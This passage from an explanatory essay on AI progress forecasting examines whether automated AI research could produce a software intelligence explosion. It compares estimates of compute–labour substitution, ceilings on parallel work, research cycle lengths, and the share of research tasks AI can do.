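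Under the shared calibration, progress accelerates only while a 1% rise in labour adds at least 0.42% to research effort. At ρ = −0.2, acceleration stops once labour has grown 5.4-fold relative to compute. Progress would still be accelerating after a thousandfold increase only if ρ were above −0.05, which corresponds to σ above 0.95.

Whitfill and Wu derive the general conditions for an explosion with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, an explosion only requires λ to exceed β, and the labour weight no longer matters. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

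### The discount for fixed compute

Fixed compute also holds research back when σ is exactly 1 and effort has no cap, because the returns to research, λ/β, are then multiplied by labour's weight, α. With the weight of one third that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget, an explosion requires λ/β above 3. Of the four software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied using author counts, only SAT solvers, at 3.54, would exceed that threshold.

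Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate from 4 to 3 to account for fixed compute. If they had used the labour weight of one half that they use elsewhere in the same paper, they would have lowered it to 2. With the same proportional adjustments afterwards, their median would have been 0.8 instead of 1.2, which implies a fizzle instead of an explosion.

Estimating the labour weight from budgets assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. Good researchers are scarce, so a company might spend more on chips even if another researcher would be worth more. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold. If that guess is right, the budget-share rule would be off by a factor of about nine, given what Anthropic spends on each.

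Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offers another estimate. He judged from informal polls that researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, which implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. With λ/β at 2.4, labour-only returns are then 1.4, compared with 0.8 under Ho and Whitfill's budget share. Both figures apply to modest changes from the present balance of inputs. If σ is below 1, the discount grows as labour outgrows compute, and at ρ = −0.2 it rises from 50% to 80% during the thousandfold jump.

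### Estimates borrowed from factories

When researchers at Epoch AI warned that compute could end a software explosion early, they had no estimate of σ for AI research. They pointed instead to US manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4. With that value, the Epoch researchers wrote, an explosion would fizzle before software had improved tenfold.

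In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculated that ρ = −0.4 would limit AI progress to about six times its current speed, but he wasn't sure where the tenfold figure came from. The shared calibration gives a similar result. If labour grows with A from its current level, without a sudden jump, progress stops accelerating after software has improved only 2.3-fold. Davidson also reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at about 2 to 100 times its current speed.

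Davidson's objection to extrapolation is hard to dismiss. In the data behind such estimates, labour per unit of capital often varies by only a factor of two. Within that range the formulas are nearly indistinguishable, because doubling labour raises output by 41% at ρ = 0 and by 38% at ρ = −0.4. A thousandfold increase in labour would raise output 32-fold at ρ = 0 but only fivefold at ρ = −0.4. He also says that economists use the CES function largely because its mathematics is convenient, and that nobody has tested it over several orders of magnitude.

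Estimates covering longer periods also tend to give a higher ρ. Charles Jones has suggested that companies can't use a sudden influx of workers well with their existing equipment, but later develop methods that suit the new ratio of workers to equipment. The Cobb-Douglas function describes economic growth well over the long run. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks rather than years. This is speculative, since finding new research methods might itself require experiments.

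Factory data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every colleague were as good as the best one instead of the median. Their median guess was six times, which already exceeds the cap of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4. If compute and labour have equal weights in AI research, the guess and the factory estimate can't both be right.

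The CES function with a negative ρ assumes that the scarcer input limits research output, however much the other grows. Davidson thinks AI research can advance by several routes, including smaller experiments, better experimental design, better tools around finished models, and systems that generate their own training data, and that progress could follow whichever route needs the least compute. He credits Greenblatt with an extreme example in which enough AI researchers do an experiment's calculations in their heads. Labour can therefore replace compute completely in principle, although those researchers would also run on chips and would use far more compute than the experiment.

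Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply a maximum speed of progress that he finds implausibly low. He doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold and, less strongly, that the speed-up would be under 30-fold. His calculation equates research effort with the pace of progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With λ = 0.6, a 32-fold cap on effort limits the pace to eightfold. A maximum of at least 30-fold would then require ρ to be above about −0.12, so the same intuitions would favour a narrower range.

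Davidson also argues that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. Whether that is true depends on the forecast. A tenfold increase in labour raises research effort 2.8-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2-fold at ρ = 0, but for a thousandfold increase the results differ by a factor of three. The feedback loop then widens the gap. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, defined as five orders of magnitude of progress within a year without more hardware. On the shared calibration, the Cobb-Douglas function (ρ = 0) produces almost exactly five orders of magnitude, while ρ = −0.2 produces one and a half.

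### What AI companies bought

As compute became cheaper, AI companies changed the amount they bought for each employee, and the size of that response can in principle reveal σ. Whitfill and Wu assume that a company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for a given amount of research. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. A company with σ = 1 then buys ten times as much compute per researcher, and its budget shares don't change. With σ = 0.5 it buys about three times as much, and with σ = 2 a hundred times as much. In general:

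ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They gave each company its own constant, which removes any lasting differences between the companies.

The first specification uses total research compute and estimates σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, and so need more compute per experiment as those models grow. It replaces K with the number of such experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable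 from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results lead to opposite forecasts. On the shared calibration with σ = 2.58, the thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 32 times as fast, and the software level becomes infinite in about a month. With σ = 0, the same increase has no effect.

Both results come from the same history. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if it could easily replace labour. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, because the experiments grew larger. If research depends on experiments of that size, the same rise in spending suggests that companies could not easily replace them with labour.

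The fit of the regressions doesn't show which version is right. The first explains 86% of the variation in compute per employee and the second explains 98%, but neither includes software progress. The 98% is also nearly automatic. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. The second regression therefore uses training compute to explain a constant multiple of training compute per employee.

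This assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the period. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The one-third figure comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which implies a ratio 27 times as high. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout the period, the regression's constant would absorb the error and σ wouldn't be biased, but a ratio that changed over time would bias σ.

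The other data also involve guesswork:

- Staff counts include operations and product employees, whose share Whitfill and Wu assume to be constant.
- Training compute is the total for each company's notable models. In years without a major release, they repeat the previous year's figure.
- Company accounts supply wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The rest come from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources, on the assumption that salaries make up 40% of total pay.
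- Compute prices are rental rates for the chips that each company was probably using.
- AI systems contribute no research labour before 2025.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. In one variation, they used local wage levels to isolate differences in pay that the companies' own research could not have caused.

| Variation | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
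|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the last row crosses the threshold of 1. The adjustment treats better software as a further fall in the price of compute, because each chip then does more useful work. At σ = 0.89, the thousandfold increase speeds up progress about fivefold, after which progress slows. The standard error is 0.10, so this estimate is compatible with the 0.95 needed for continued acceleration.

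Compute per employee, relative prices and model size all grew strongly over the decade, so their effects are hard to separate. If the first specification were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. In an earlier version of the work, Whitfill and Wu therefore leaned towards the near-frontier specification, though they acknowledged that this argument fails if both specifications are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

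### Whether experiments get cheaper

The cap on research effort depends on the assumption that a fixed amount of compute allows a fixed amount of experimentation. Forethought disputes this, arguing that if A doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. When both inputs grow in proportion to A, research effort does too, whatever the value of σ. The exponent in the growth law becomes λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ exceeds β.

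Whether experiments need less compute as software improves affects the forecast more than any plausible change in ρ. At ρ = −0.2, the thousandfold increase still speeds up progress only fourfold at first. But if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the software level A rises, A becomes infinite in less than eight months. Even at ρ = −0.4, this takes about a year.

Sceptics can answer that the useful experiments are those near the size of the largest training runs. If so, better algorithms let a company train a stronger model with its largest run, but they don't let it run more useful experiments, because each one takes as much compute as before. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by the compute of a leading training run, and software efficiency cancels out of that ratio.

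Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, because leading training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute and fewer such experiments were possible. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the research workforce also grew greatly and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

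The evidence on small experiments is mixed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the largest past advances, and could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. Gundlach and colleagues measured scale-dependent gains, which support this finding. But the transformer's advantage widened with scale even among their tiny models, so small experiments can reveal some of these innovations early.

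A company could also stop enlarging its leading models for a while and instead train systems of the same capability with less and less compute, which would free chips for more experiments. Efficiency would improve faster, but more capable systems would be delayed. How well this works depends on both training efficiency, which reduces the compute each experiment needs, and running efficiency, which reduces the compute each AI researcher needs. If σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually holds back research effort.

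### Eight orders of magnitude of compute

Past growth in compute is hard to reconcile with a strongly negative ρ. Greenblatt pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while the number of people doing leading AI research grew by three or perhaps four. If the inputs were hard to substitute, one of them should have become nearly useless.

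The CES function shows how large this effect would be. Suppose the ratio of compute to labour has risen by 4.5 orders of magnitude since 2012, and ρ = −0.4. If compute and labour are equally important today, 1% more researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by less than 0.02%, which would mean that hiring was almost pointless for years. If they were equally important in 2012, 1% more compute today would raise research effort by less than 0.02%, which is hard to reconcile with companies spending more on compute than on researchers. At ρ = −0.2, the figure is 0.11% in both cases, so history is much weaker evidence against Davidson's lower bound than against the factory estimate.

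Company budgets are also hard to reconcile with σ below 1, which implies that companies spend a shrinking share of their money on compute as it gets cheaper. In Whitfill and Wu's data, that share grows instead.

Davidson found this argument convincing against the simple CES function, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. The argument is weaker if the inputs are labour and near-frontier experiments. He thinks the number of such experiments has stayed about the same or fallen slightly, while labour grew about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold imbalance reduces the effect of 1% more labour from 0.5% to 0.28%. Extra researchers would be less useful than before but still worth hiring. The rising cost of each experiment also explains why companies spend more on compute.

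Greenblatt challenged the near-frontier version with a thought experiment about a company that has all of OpenAI's compute, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. That company would presumably make much slower progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster and better researchers ran out at exactly OpenAI's present level. Davidson considers this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one. A defender could reply that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more, which would be evidence that compute is already scarce.

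### How forecasting models combine the inputs

Davidson and Houlden's example of full automation, with 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, shows how much a published forecast can depend on σ. Its 15-fold acceleration comes from the Cobb-Douglas function, with λ applied only to the number of researchers:

rise in pace = 30^(αλ) × 30^α = 30^0.3 × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 = 15

The published formula misprints the first exponent, which should be αλ. With the same inputs, a CES function predicts that progress speeds up only 7.5-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 4.3-fold at ρ = −0.4. In the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson concedes that assuming Cobb-Douglas was probably a little too optimistic about substitution.

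The maximum pace of progress also depends on what λ applies to. If duplication affects only the number of researchers, a cap of 32 allows progress to be up to 32 times as fast. If λ applies to all research effort, as in the general law, the same cap allows progress to be only eight times as fast.

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, announced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), applies a cap to only part of research. It uses a CES function with ρ at about −0.155 to combine coding labour and experimental compute into "experiment throughput", the rate at which a laboratory can run experiments. Before entering the function, coding labour is raised to a power of about 0.5 and compute to 0.65, so both have diminishing returns. If the two had equal weights, a thousandfold increase in coding labour with compute fixed would raise throughput 4.5-fold, and unlimited coding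 labour would raise it nearly 90-fold. The forecasters are very unsure of the cap. Their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the current speed.

The model then multiplies throughput by research taste:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Because taste is outside the CES function, research effort can keep rising after throughput reaches its cap. Suppose each doubling of software produces m doublings of taste. With throughput and training compute fixed, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(m − β), so progress accelerates if m is larger than β. With one forecaster's settings, the model gives a 38% chance that taste alone is enough to cause this acceleration. Tadepalli avoids the cap on throughput by leaving experimental compute out of his model, though he acknowledges that it could be a strong complement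 to labour.

The AI Futures Project's formula assumes that a tenfold improvement in taste is worth as much as ten times more experiments, however few experiments the laboratory can run. This may overstate the value of taste. Researchers develop taste partly by seeing how experiments turn out, and what they have learned may become less useful as the field changes. A shortage of compute could then slow the improvement of taste as well.

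## Limits on parallel work and on the length of a research cycle

A power law puts no limit on how fast research can go. With λ = 0.6, a laboratory could make a year's worth of progress in five minutes if it had about 230 million times as much research effort. A CES function with a negative ρ doesn't rule this out, because it caps effort only while one input is fixed, and a laboratory could increase both. But some steps in research have to happen in order, because nobody can build on the result of an experiment before it has finished.

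*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would first have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, traces the problem to the nature of ideas. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper adds nothing to knowledge. The parallel exponent λ allows for some of this duplication, but at λ = 0.6 each doubling of effort still speeds up progress by 52%, no matter how many doublings came before.

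### Logarithmic returns

A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits Trammell with the point, replaces the power law with a logarithm. The reasoning is that a growing population of AI researchers would start with the work that is easiest to divide. What remains is harder and harder to share out, until extra researchers have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments. The formula is:

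growth rate of A = θ × ln(R)

Here A is the technology of the whole economy. Each tenfold increase in research effort adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it.

The result depends on the unit of R. If R is a head count and a laboratory starts with 1,000 researchers, a thousandfold increase only doubles the pace, since ln(1,000,000) is twice ln(1,000). The same increase would quadruple the pace of a laboratory that starts with ten researchers. The footnote avoids this arbitrariness by using a unit for which 1% more effort raises the pace by 0.75% today, as in the paper's main model. Ten million times as much effort then raises productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, a 13-fold increase. A power law with an exponent of 0.75 would immediately raise growth about 178,000-fold.

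A 13-fold faster pace is just enough to meet the paper's main forecast of a century of technological progress within a decade. But the formula leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and according to the footnote, the case is no longer clear once that difficulty is included. The omission also makes the formula a poor description of the past. If research effort grows by 4% a year, as the paper assumes, the formula implies that technology was not advancing at all 34 years ago.

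Applying the logarithm to z, the ratio of actual effort to the effort needed to keep up with rising difficulty, solves this problem:

growth rate of A = θ × (1 + λ × ln z)

Like the power law, this version fits the made-up record exactly, and the two give similar results for small changes. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 21% under this version and 23% under the power law.

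The two differ when labour increases a thousandfold. With logarithmic returns, progress speeds up 3.1-fold instead of 7.9-fold, and if labour keeps growing with A, a thousandfold gain in software takes 23 months instead of eight. The growth rate keeps rising after the jump but takes more than 12 years to double, by which time software would have improved by 27 orders of magnitude, far beyond any plausible ceiling. For practical purposes, logarithmic returns therefore produce a single step up in speed instead of an explosion.

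They do not set a strict limit. Enough researchers could still produce a year's progress in five minutes, but the number required would have about 150,000 digits.

### A ceiling that rises with technology

Trammell has also proposed a formula with a true upper bound. Ho and Whitfill describe it as a CES function of research effort and the software level, with a negative ρ. One way to write this is to replace R in the general law with usable effort:

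usable effort = (w × R^ρ + (1 − w) × P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. P measures how much research a laboratory can run in parallel, and in Ho and Whitfill's description it is simply the software level A. As in the case of fixed compute, a negative ρ sets a cap:

maximum usable effort = (1 − w)^(1/ρ) × P

Suppose R and P both equal 1 today, the weights are equal and ρ is −0.3. Usable effort can then rise at most tenfold, and with λ = 0.6 progress can be at most four times as fast as now. Even infinitely many researchers with infinite compute could improve software by only 0.004% in five minutes.

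This bound holds at a given moment and rises as P improves. In the 2026 article, Trammell calls P "parallelization technology" and treats it as something researchers have to develop, with Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. Trammell also simplifies the rule so that whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the means of using them in parallel, limits progress. The CES function reduces to this rule when ρ is extremely negative.

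Whether an explosion happens then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose it is proportional to A^φ. While the ceiling holds research back, the general law becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(φλ − β)

Growth accelerates if φ is above β/λ, which is 0.417 on the shared calibration. The growth rate is constant if φ is exactly 0.417 and falls if φ is lower. When labour follows A and compute stays fixed, research effort grows in proportion to A^0.5, so the ceiling eventually stops mattering if φ is above 0.5. These ranges correspond to Trammell's three cases: an explosion as in the conventional model if φ is above 0.5, a slower explosion if φ is between 0.417 and 0.5, and faster growth that never accelerates indefinitely if φ is 0.417 or lower.

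The table shows the effect of increasing labour a thousandfold, and then letting it grow with A, in a laboratory whose present methods can use up to ten times its present research effort. The pace initially rises fourfold in every row except the last, where it rises 7.9-fold.

| How fast the ceiling rises, φ | Thousandfold gain in software | Millionfold gain | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | Never |
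| 0.417 | 19 months | 3.2 years | Never |
| 0.45 | 18 months | 2.8 years | 11 years |
| 0.55 | 15 months | 23 months | 3.1 years |
| No ceiling | 8 months | 14 months | 2.3 years |

In the middle rows, the ceiling roughly doubles the time to a thousandfold gain. Whether software ever becomes infinite depends on small differences in φ, which have little effect on the first few orders of magnitude of improvement.

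### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

Every row of the table reproduces the made-up record perfectly. Research effort in the record never reaches the ceiling, so the ceiling has no effect on the data. Trammell thinks real history looks similar, and that a shortage of research inputs has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them.

A ceiling that did hold research back could be just as hard to detect. If P grew in step with research effort, ρ and w cannot be estimated from the record, just as σ cannot be estimated when labour and compute grow equally. A also enters the formula twice, because better software makes further ideas harder to find but lets more researchers work at once. When the ceiling binds, the growth rate depends only on the difference φλ − β, so a forecaster could mistake a fast-rising ceiling for low difficulty. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the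 new form is harder to estimate.

The record does rule out some combinations. If the ceiling rises in proportion to A, it rose 530,000-fold over the 12 years, while effort grew 240-fold. A ceiling that did not slow progress at the start must therefore now be at least 2,200 times present effort. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, the thousandfold increase in labour raises effort only 32-fold, so this ceiling would not affect the test.

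In Trammell's model, existing estimates of the returns to research can still rule out an explosion, but they can't show on their own that one will happen. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, the feedback loop dies out with or without a ceiling. If software has improved faster, an explosion also requires parallelisation technology to keep up, and Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast that technology improves.

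Automation might itself raise the ceiling on parallel work. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that the number able to work together productively could jump when they replace humans. In the example above, raising the ceiling from ten to 32 times present effort would restore the full 7.9-fold acceleration. But copies of one AI system tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

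In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, Trammell argued that the power law could be wrong in either direction. Human researchers coordinate slowly because each knows little about what the others are doing. An AI company could build one larger mind instead of adding more separate ones. If that avoids some of the losses from dividing up work, a constant λ estimated from human teams would be too pessimistic.

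### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The length of a research cycle also limits progress. Ord calls this length the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Growth can reach infinity by a definite date, which Ord calls singular growth, only if the generation time is short.

Singular growth is a special case of growth that is faster than exponential. In a power law the two always occur together, because any exponent above the threshold produces both. Ord separates them by allowing the rate of change of A to be any function f(A). Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A eventually exceeds every fixed number. To find out whether A also becomes infinite by some date, one adds up the time needed for each small step upwards:

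time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the sum is finite, growth is singular. Ord's main counterexample is f(A) = A × ln(A). Its integral is ln(ln A), which grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite at any date. It still grows as an exponential of an exponential:

A(t) = A0^(e^t)

Under the rule that never reaches infinity, A grows from 10 to about 500 after one unit of time and to 10^20 after three. Under the rule f(A) = A^1.1, A starts from the same value and becomes infinite after 7.9 units, but it has reached only about 1,100 after three. The first rule is far ahead for most of the period.

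Growth between exponential and singular could arise if each of A researchers contributed in proportion to ln(A), for instance because each benefits slightly from the others' work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 for the same reason. Logarithmic returns to z also produce such growth when labour grows with A, since the growth rate then rises linearly with ln(A). Ord concedes that only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential and singular growth, and that duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push growth out of that range.

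The range becomes much wider when research happens in separate cycles. If every cycle takes three months, a laboratory completes only four a year. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite at every date, however high the returns to research. Even f(A) = A², which is strongly singular in continuous time, gives only doubly exponential growth when the cycle length is fixed.

Ord's theorem covers cycles of any length. A becomes infinite by a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

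- The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the cycles add up to infinity.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave a simple case in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take four years in total and the gains are unlimited, so both conditions hold.

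If research cycles shorten too slowly, A cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each cycle. In one of Ord's examples, the nth cycle lasts 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. In another, the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. These lengths add up to about 101 months, so A becomes infinite after just over eight years. If A starts at 1 in both examples, then after four cycles, or about two months, it has passed 10^600 in the first but only reached about 3 in the second.

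The theorem therefore describes the mathematical limit, and forecasting the next few years requires other information. Using the shared calibration, suppose researchers work through each cycle at the pace the last finished system allows, and all their improvements become available at the end of the cycle.

| Length of each cycle | Thousandfold gain in software | Millionfold gain | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
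| Continuous improvement | 8 months | 14 months | 2.3 years |
| 3 months | 9 months | 15 months | Never |
| 1 year | 12 months | 24 months | Never |

Three-month cycles remove the infinity and delay the first six orders of magnitude by about a month. The row for one-year cycles is hard to believe because it requires a single cycle to improve software about 6,000-fold. If no cycle could improve software more than tenfold, three-month cycles would allow at most four orders of magnitude a year, and growth would eventually become exponential.

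Ord thinks a path like this is quite plausible. Growth would be faster than exponential while automation shortened the research cycles, return to exponential at machine speed once the cycles could get no shorter, and then level off near a ceiling. Ord isn't reassured that growth would never become infinite, since ten times the human pace would already bring a decade of progress each year.

An infinite value can also mean less than it seems to. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, even though the change is ordinary when measured as a percentage. Similarly, AI systems with unlimited software efficiency might still be weak at tasks whose results can't be scored automatically.

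### Whether training runs can be shortened

The slowest necessary step sets the length of a cycle, and for many improvements that step is training a new model. If A doubles, the same chips can train a model of the same capability in half the time. A company that used every gain to shorten training could meet Ord's first condition. If the first cycle takes 90 days, and each cycle doubles A and halves the length of the next, all the cycles together take 180 days.

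By this arithmetic, a 90-day training run would take about two hours after a thousandfold gain and about eight seconds after a millionfold gain. Such short runs are implausible, partly because some calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell points out that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance such as faster chips. Companies may also prefer to use efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to shorten runs.

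Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that repeatedly speed up their own training, but Ord notes that they don't suggest this could continue indefinitely. How quickly software improves depends largely on the shortest cycle that laboratories can reach. If cycles in the example always took at least a day, software would still improve a thousandfold in 182 days and a millionfold in 192. With a minimum of 30 days, the same gains would take about 12 and 22 months.

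Some feedback loops don't involve training. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around a finished model in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model doesn't change. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips, by contrast, could take decades. An explosion driven by software could avoid that delay, but it would still have to wait months for training whenever further progress required a new model.

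## AI labour that can do only some research tasks

Every formula so far has allowed AI systems to replace human researchers at any task. Real systems do some research tasks well and fail at others, and two models from 2026 account for this. In one, the tasks that only humans can do hold back research as a whole, however much AI labour is available. In the other, AI agents find all the improvements within their ability and then add nothing more until a better AI model arrives.

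### Tasks that depend on one another

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that research needs all of them. Capability, written f here, is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. This compute runs AI researchers, not experiments.

Let H be the number of human researchers, and X the number of humans that the AI labour is worth on the tasks it can do. If the company assigns people and chips in the best possible way, its research capacity is:

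R = (f^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − f)^(1/σ) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This is a CES function whose weights depend on what AI can do. Here σ measures how far extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value from an earlier Epoch AI model of automation, which puts ρ at about −0.64. The formula applies when f is below X/(H + X). Above that share, AI labour is spread so thinly that people also work on the automated tasks, and R is H + X.

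Unlimited AI labour makes the first term vanish, which leaves a cap set by the human researchers:

maximum R = H × (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do half the tasks, humans can concentrate on the other half, with twice as many people on each. Research capacity can then at most double if σ is zero. If σ is 0.61, plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of work on the others, and capacity can reach at most 5.9 times the human-only level.

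In the thousandfold test, AI labour worth 1,000 times the human workforce arrives all at once. The last column of the table replaces labour with research capacity in the shared calibration and keeps the discount for fixed experimental compute.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Rise in research capacity | Cap with unlimited AI labour | Immediate rise in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1× | 2.1× | 1.2× |
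| 50% | 5.8× | 5.9× | 1.7× |
| 75% | 31× | 35× | 2.8× |
| 90% | 207× | 367× | 4.9× |
| 99% | 959× | 134,000× | 7.8× |
| All | 1,001× | None | 7.9× |

When AI can do 50% of research tasks, a further thousandfold increase in AI labour would raise the company's research capacity by only 2%. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% increases capacity about 36-fold with no extra chips.

### Why both have to improve

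Better software raises both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli assumes that each 1% rise in A cuts the share of tasks only humans can do by μ% and raises the output of AI labour by η%. Research capacity then faces two limits. It can never exceed the total supply of labour, H + X, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. It also can't exceed the cap set by the human-only tasks, which grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1 − σ)). In the long run, the slower of the two determines how fast research capacity grows, so the general law becomes:

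growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ × m − β), where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ)

An explosion therefore requires two inequalities to hold together:

- λη/β > 1. Tadepalli calls this ratio the efficiency returns.
- λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1. This ratio is the capability returns.

If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, while the company waits for its human researchers to do the rest. If capability improves without efficiency, a fixed stock of chips must be spread across more and more tasks. The number of AI researchers never grows, so rising difficulty eventually slows progress, as it does in the fixed-labour version of the thousandfold test.

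In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. An explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a similar result for software and hardware research together, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back progress.

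Under the shared calibration, capability improves fast enough for an explosion if each tenfold gain in software cuts the human-only share of tasks by at least 53%. The next table varies the size of this cut. AI can do half the tasks at the time of the jump in every row except the last, and AI labour then grows in proportion to A.

| Cut in the human-only share per tenfold gain in software | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinite |
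|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 10 years | 65 years | Never |
| 37% | 17 months | 5.3 years | 15 years | Never |
| 68% | 13 months | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 9 months | 15 months | 21 months | 2.9 years |
| AI can do every task from the start | 3 months | 8 months | 14 months | 2.3 years |

In the first row, a thousandfold gain takes longer than the 6.3 years it would have taken at the old pace, because the company has stopped adding people and compute. The tasks AI can't do also delay the first tenfold gain by at least six months, whereas changing the exponents made almost no difference at that stage.

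Some of this pattern is visible inside AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday by mid-August. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. These figures fit the idea that research tasks depend on one another, but they don't give a value for σ, and Tadepalli notes that no direct estimate exists.

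### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

If past growth was steady, each kind of returns is a ratio of growth rates, as λ/β is. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research capacity. Capability returns are the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by the product of (1 − σ) and the growth rate of research capacity. Tadepalli measures research capacity by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which has grown at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year since late 2022.

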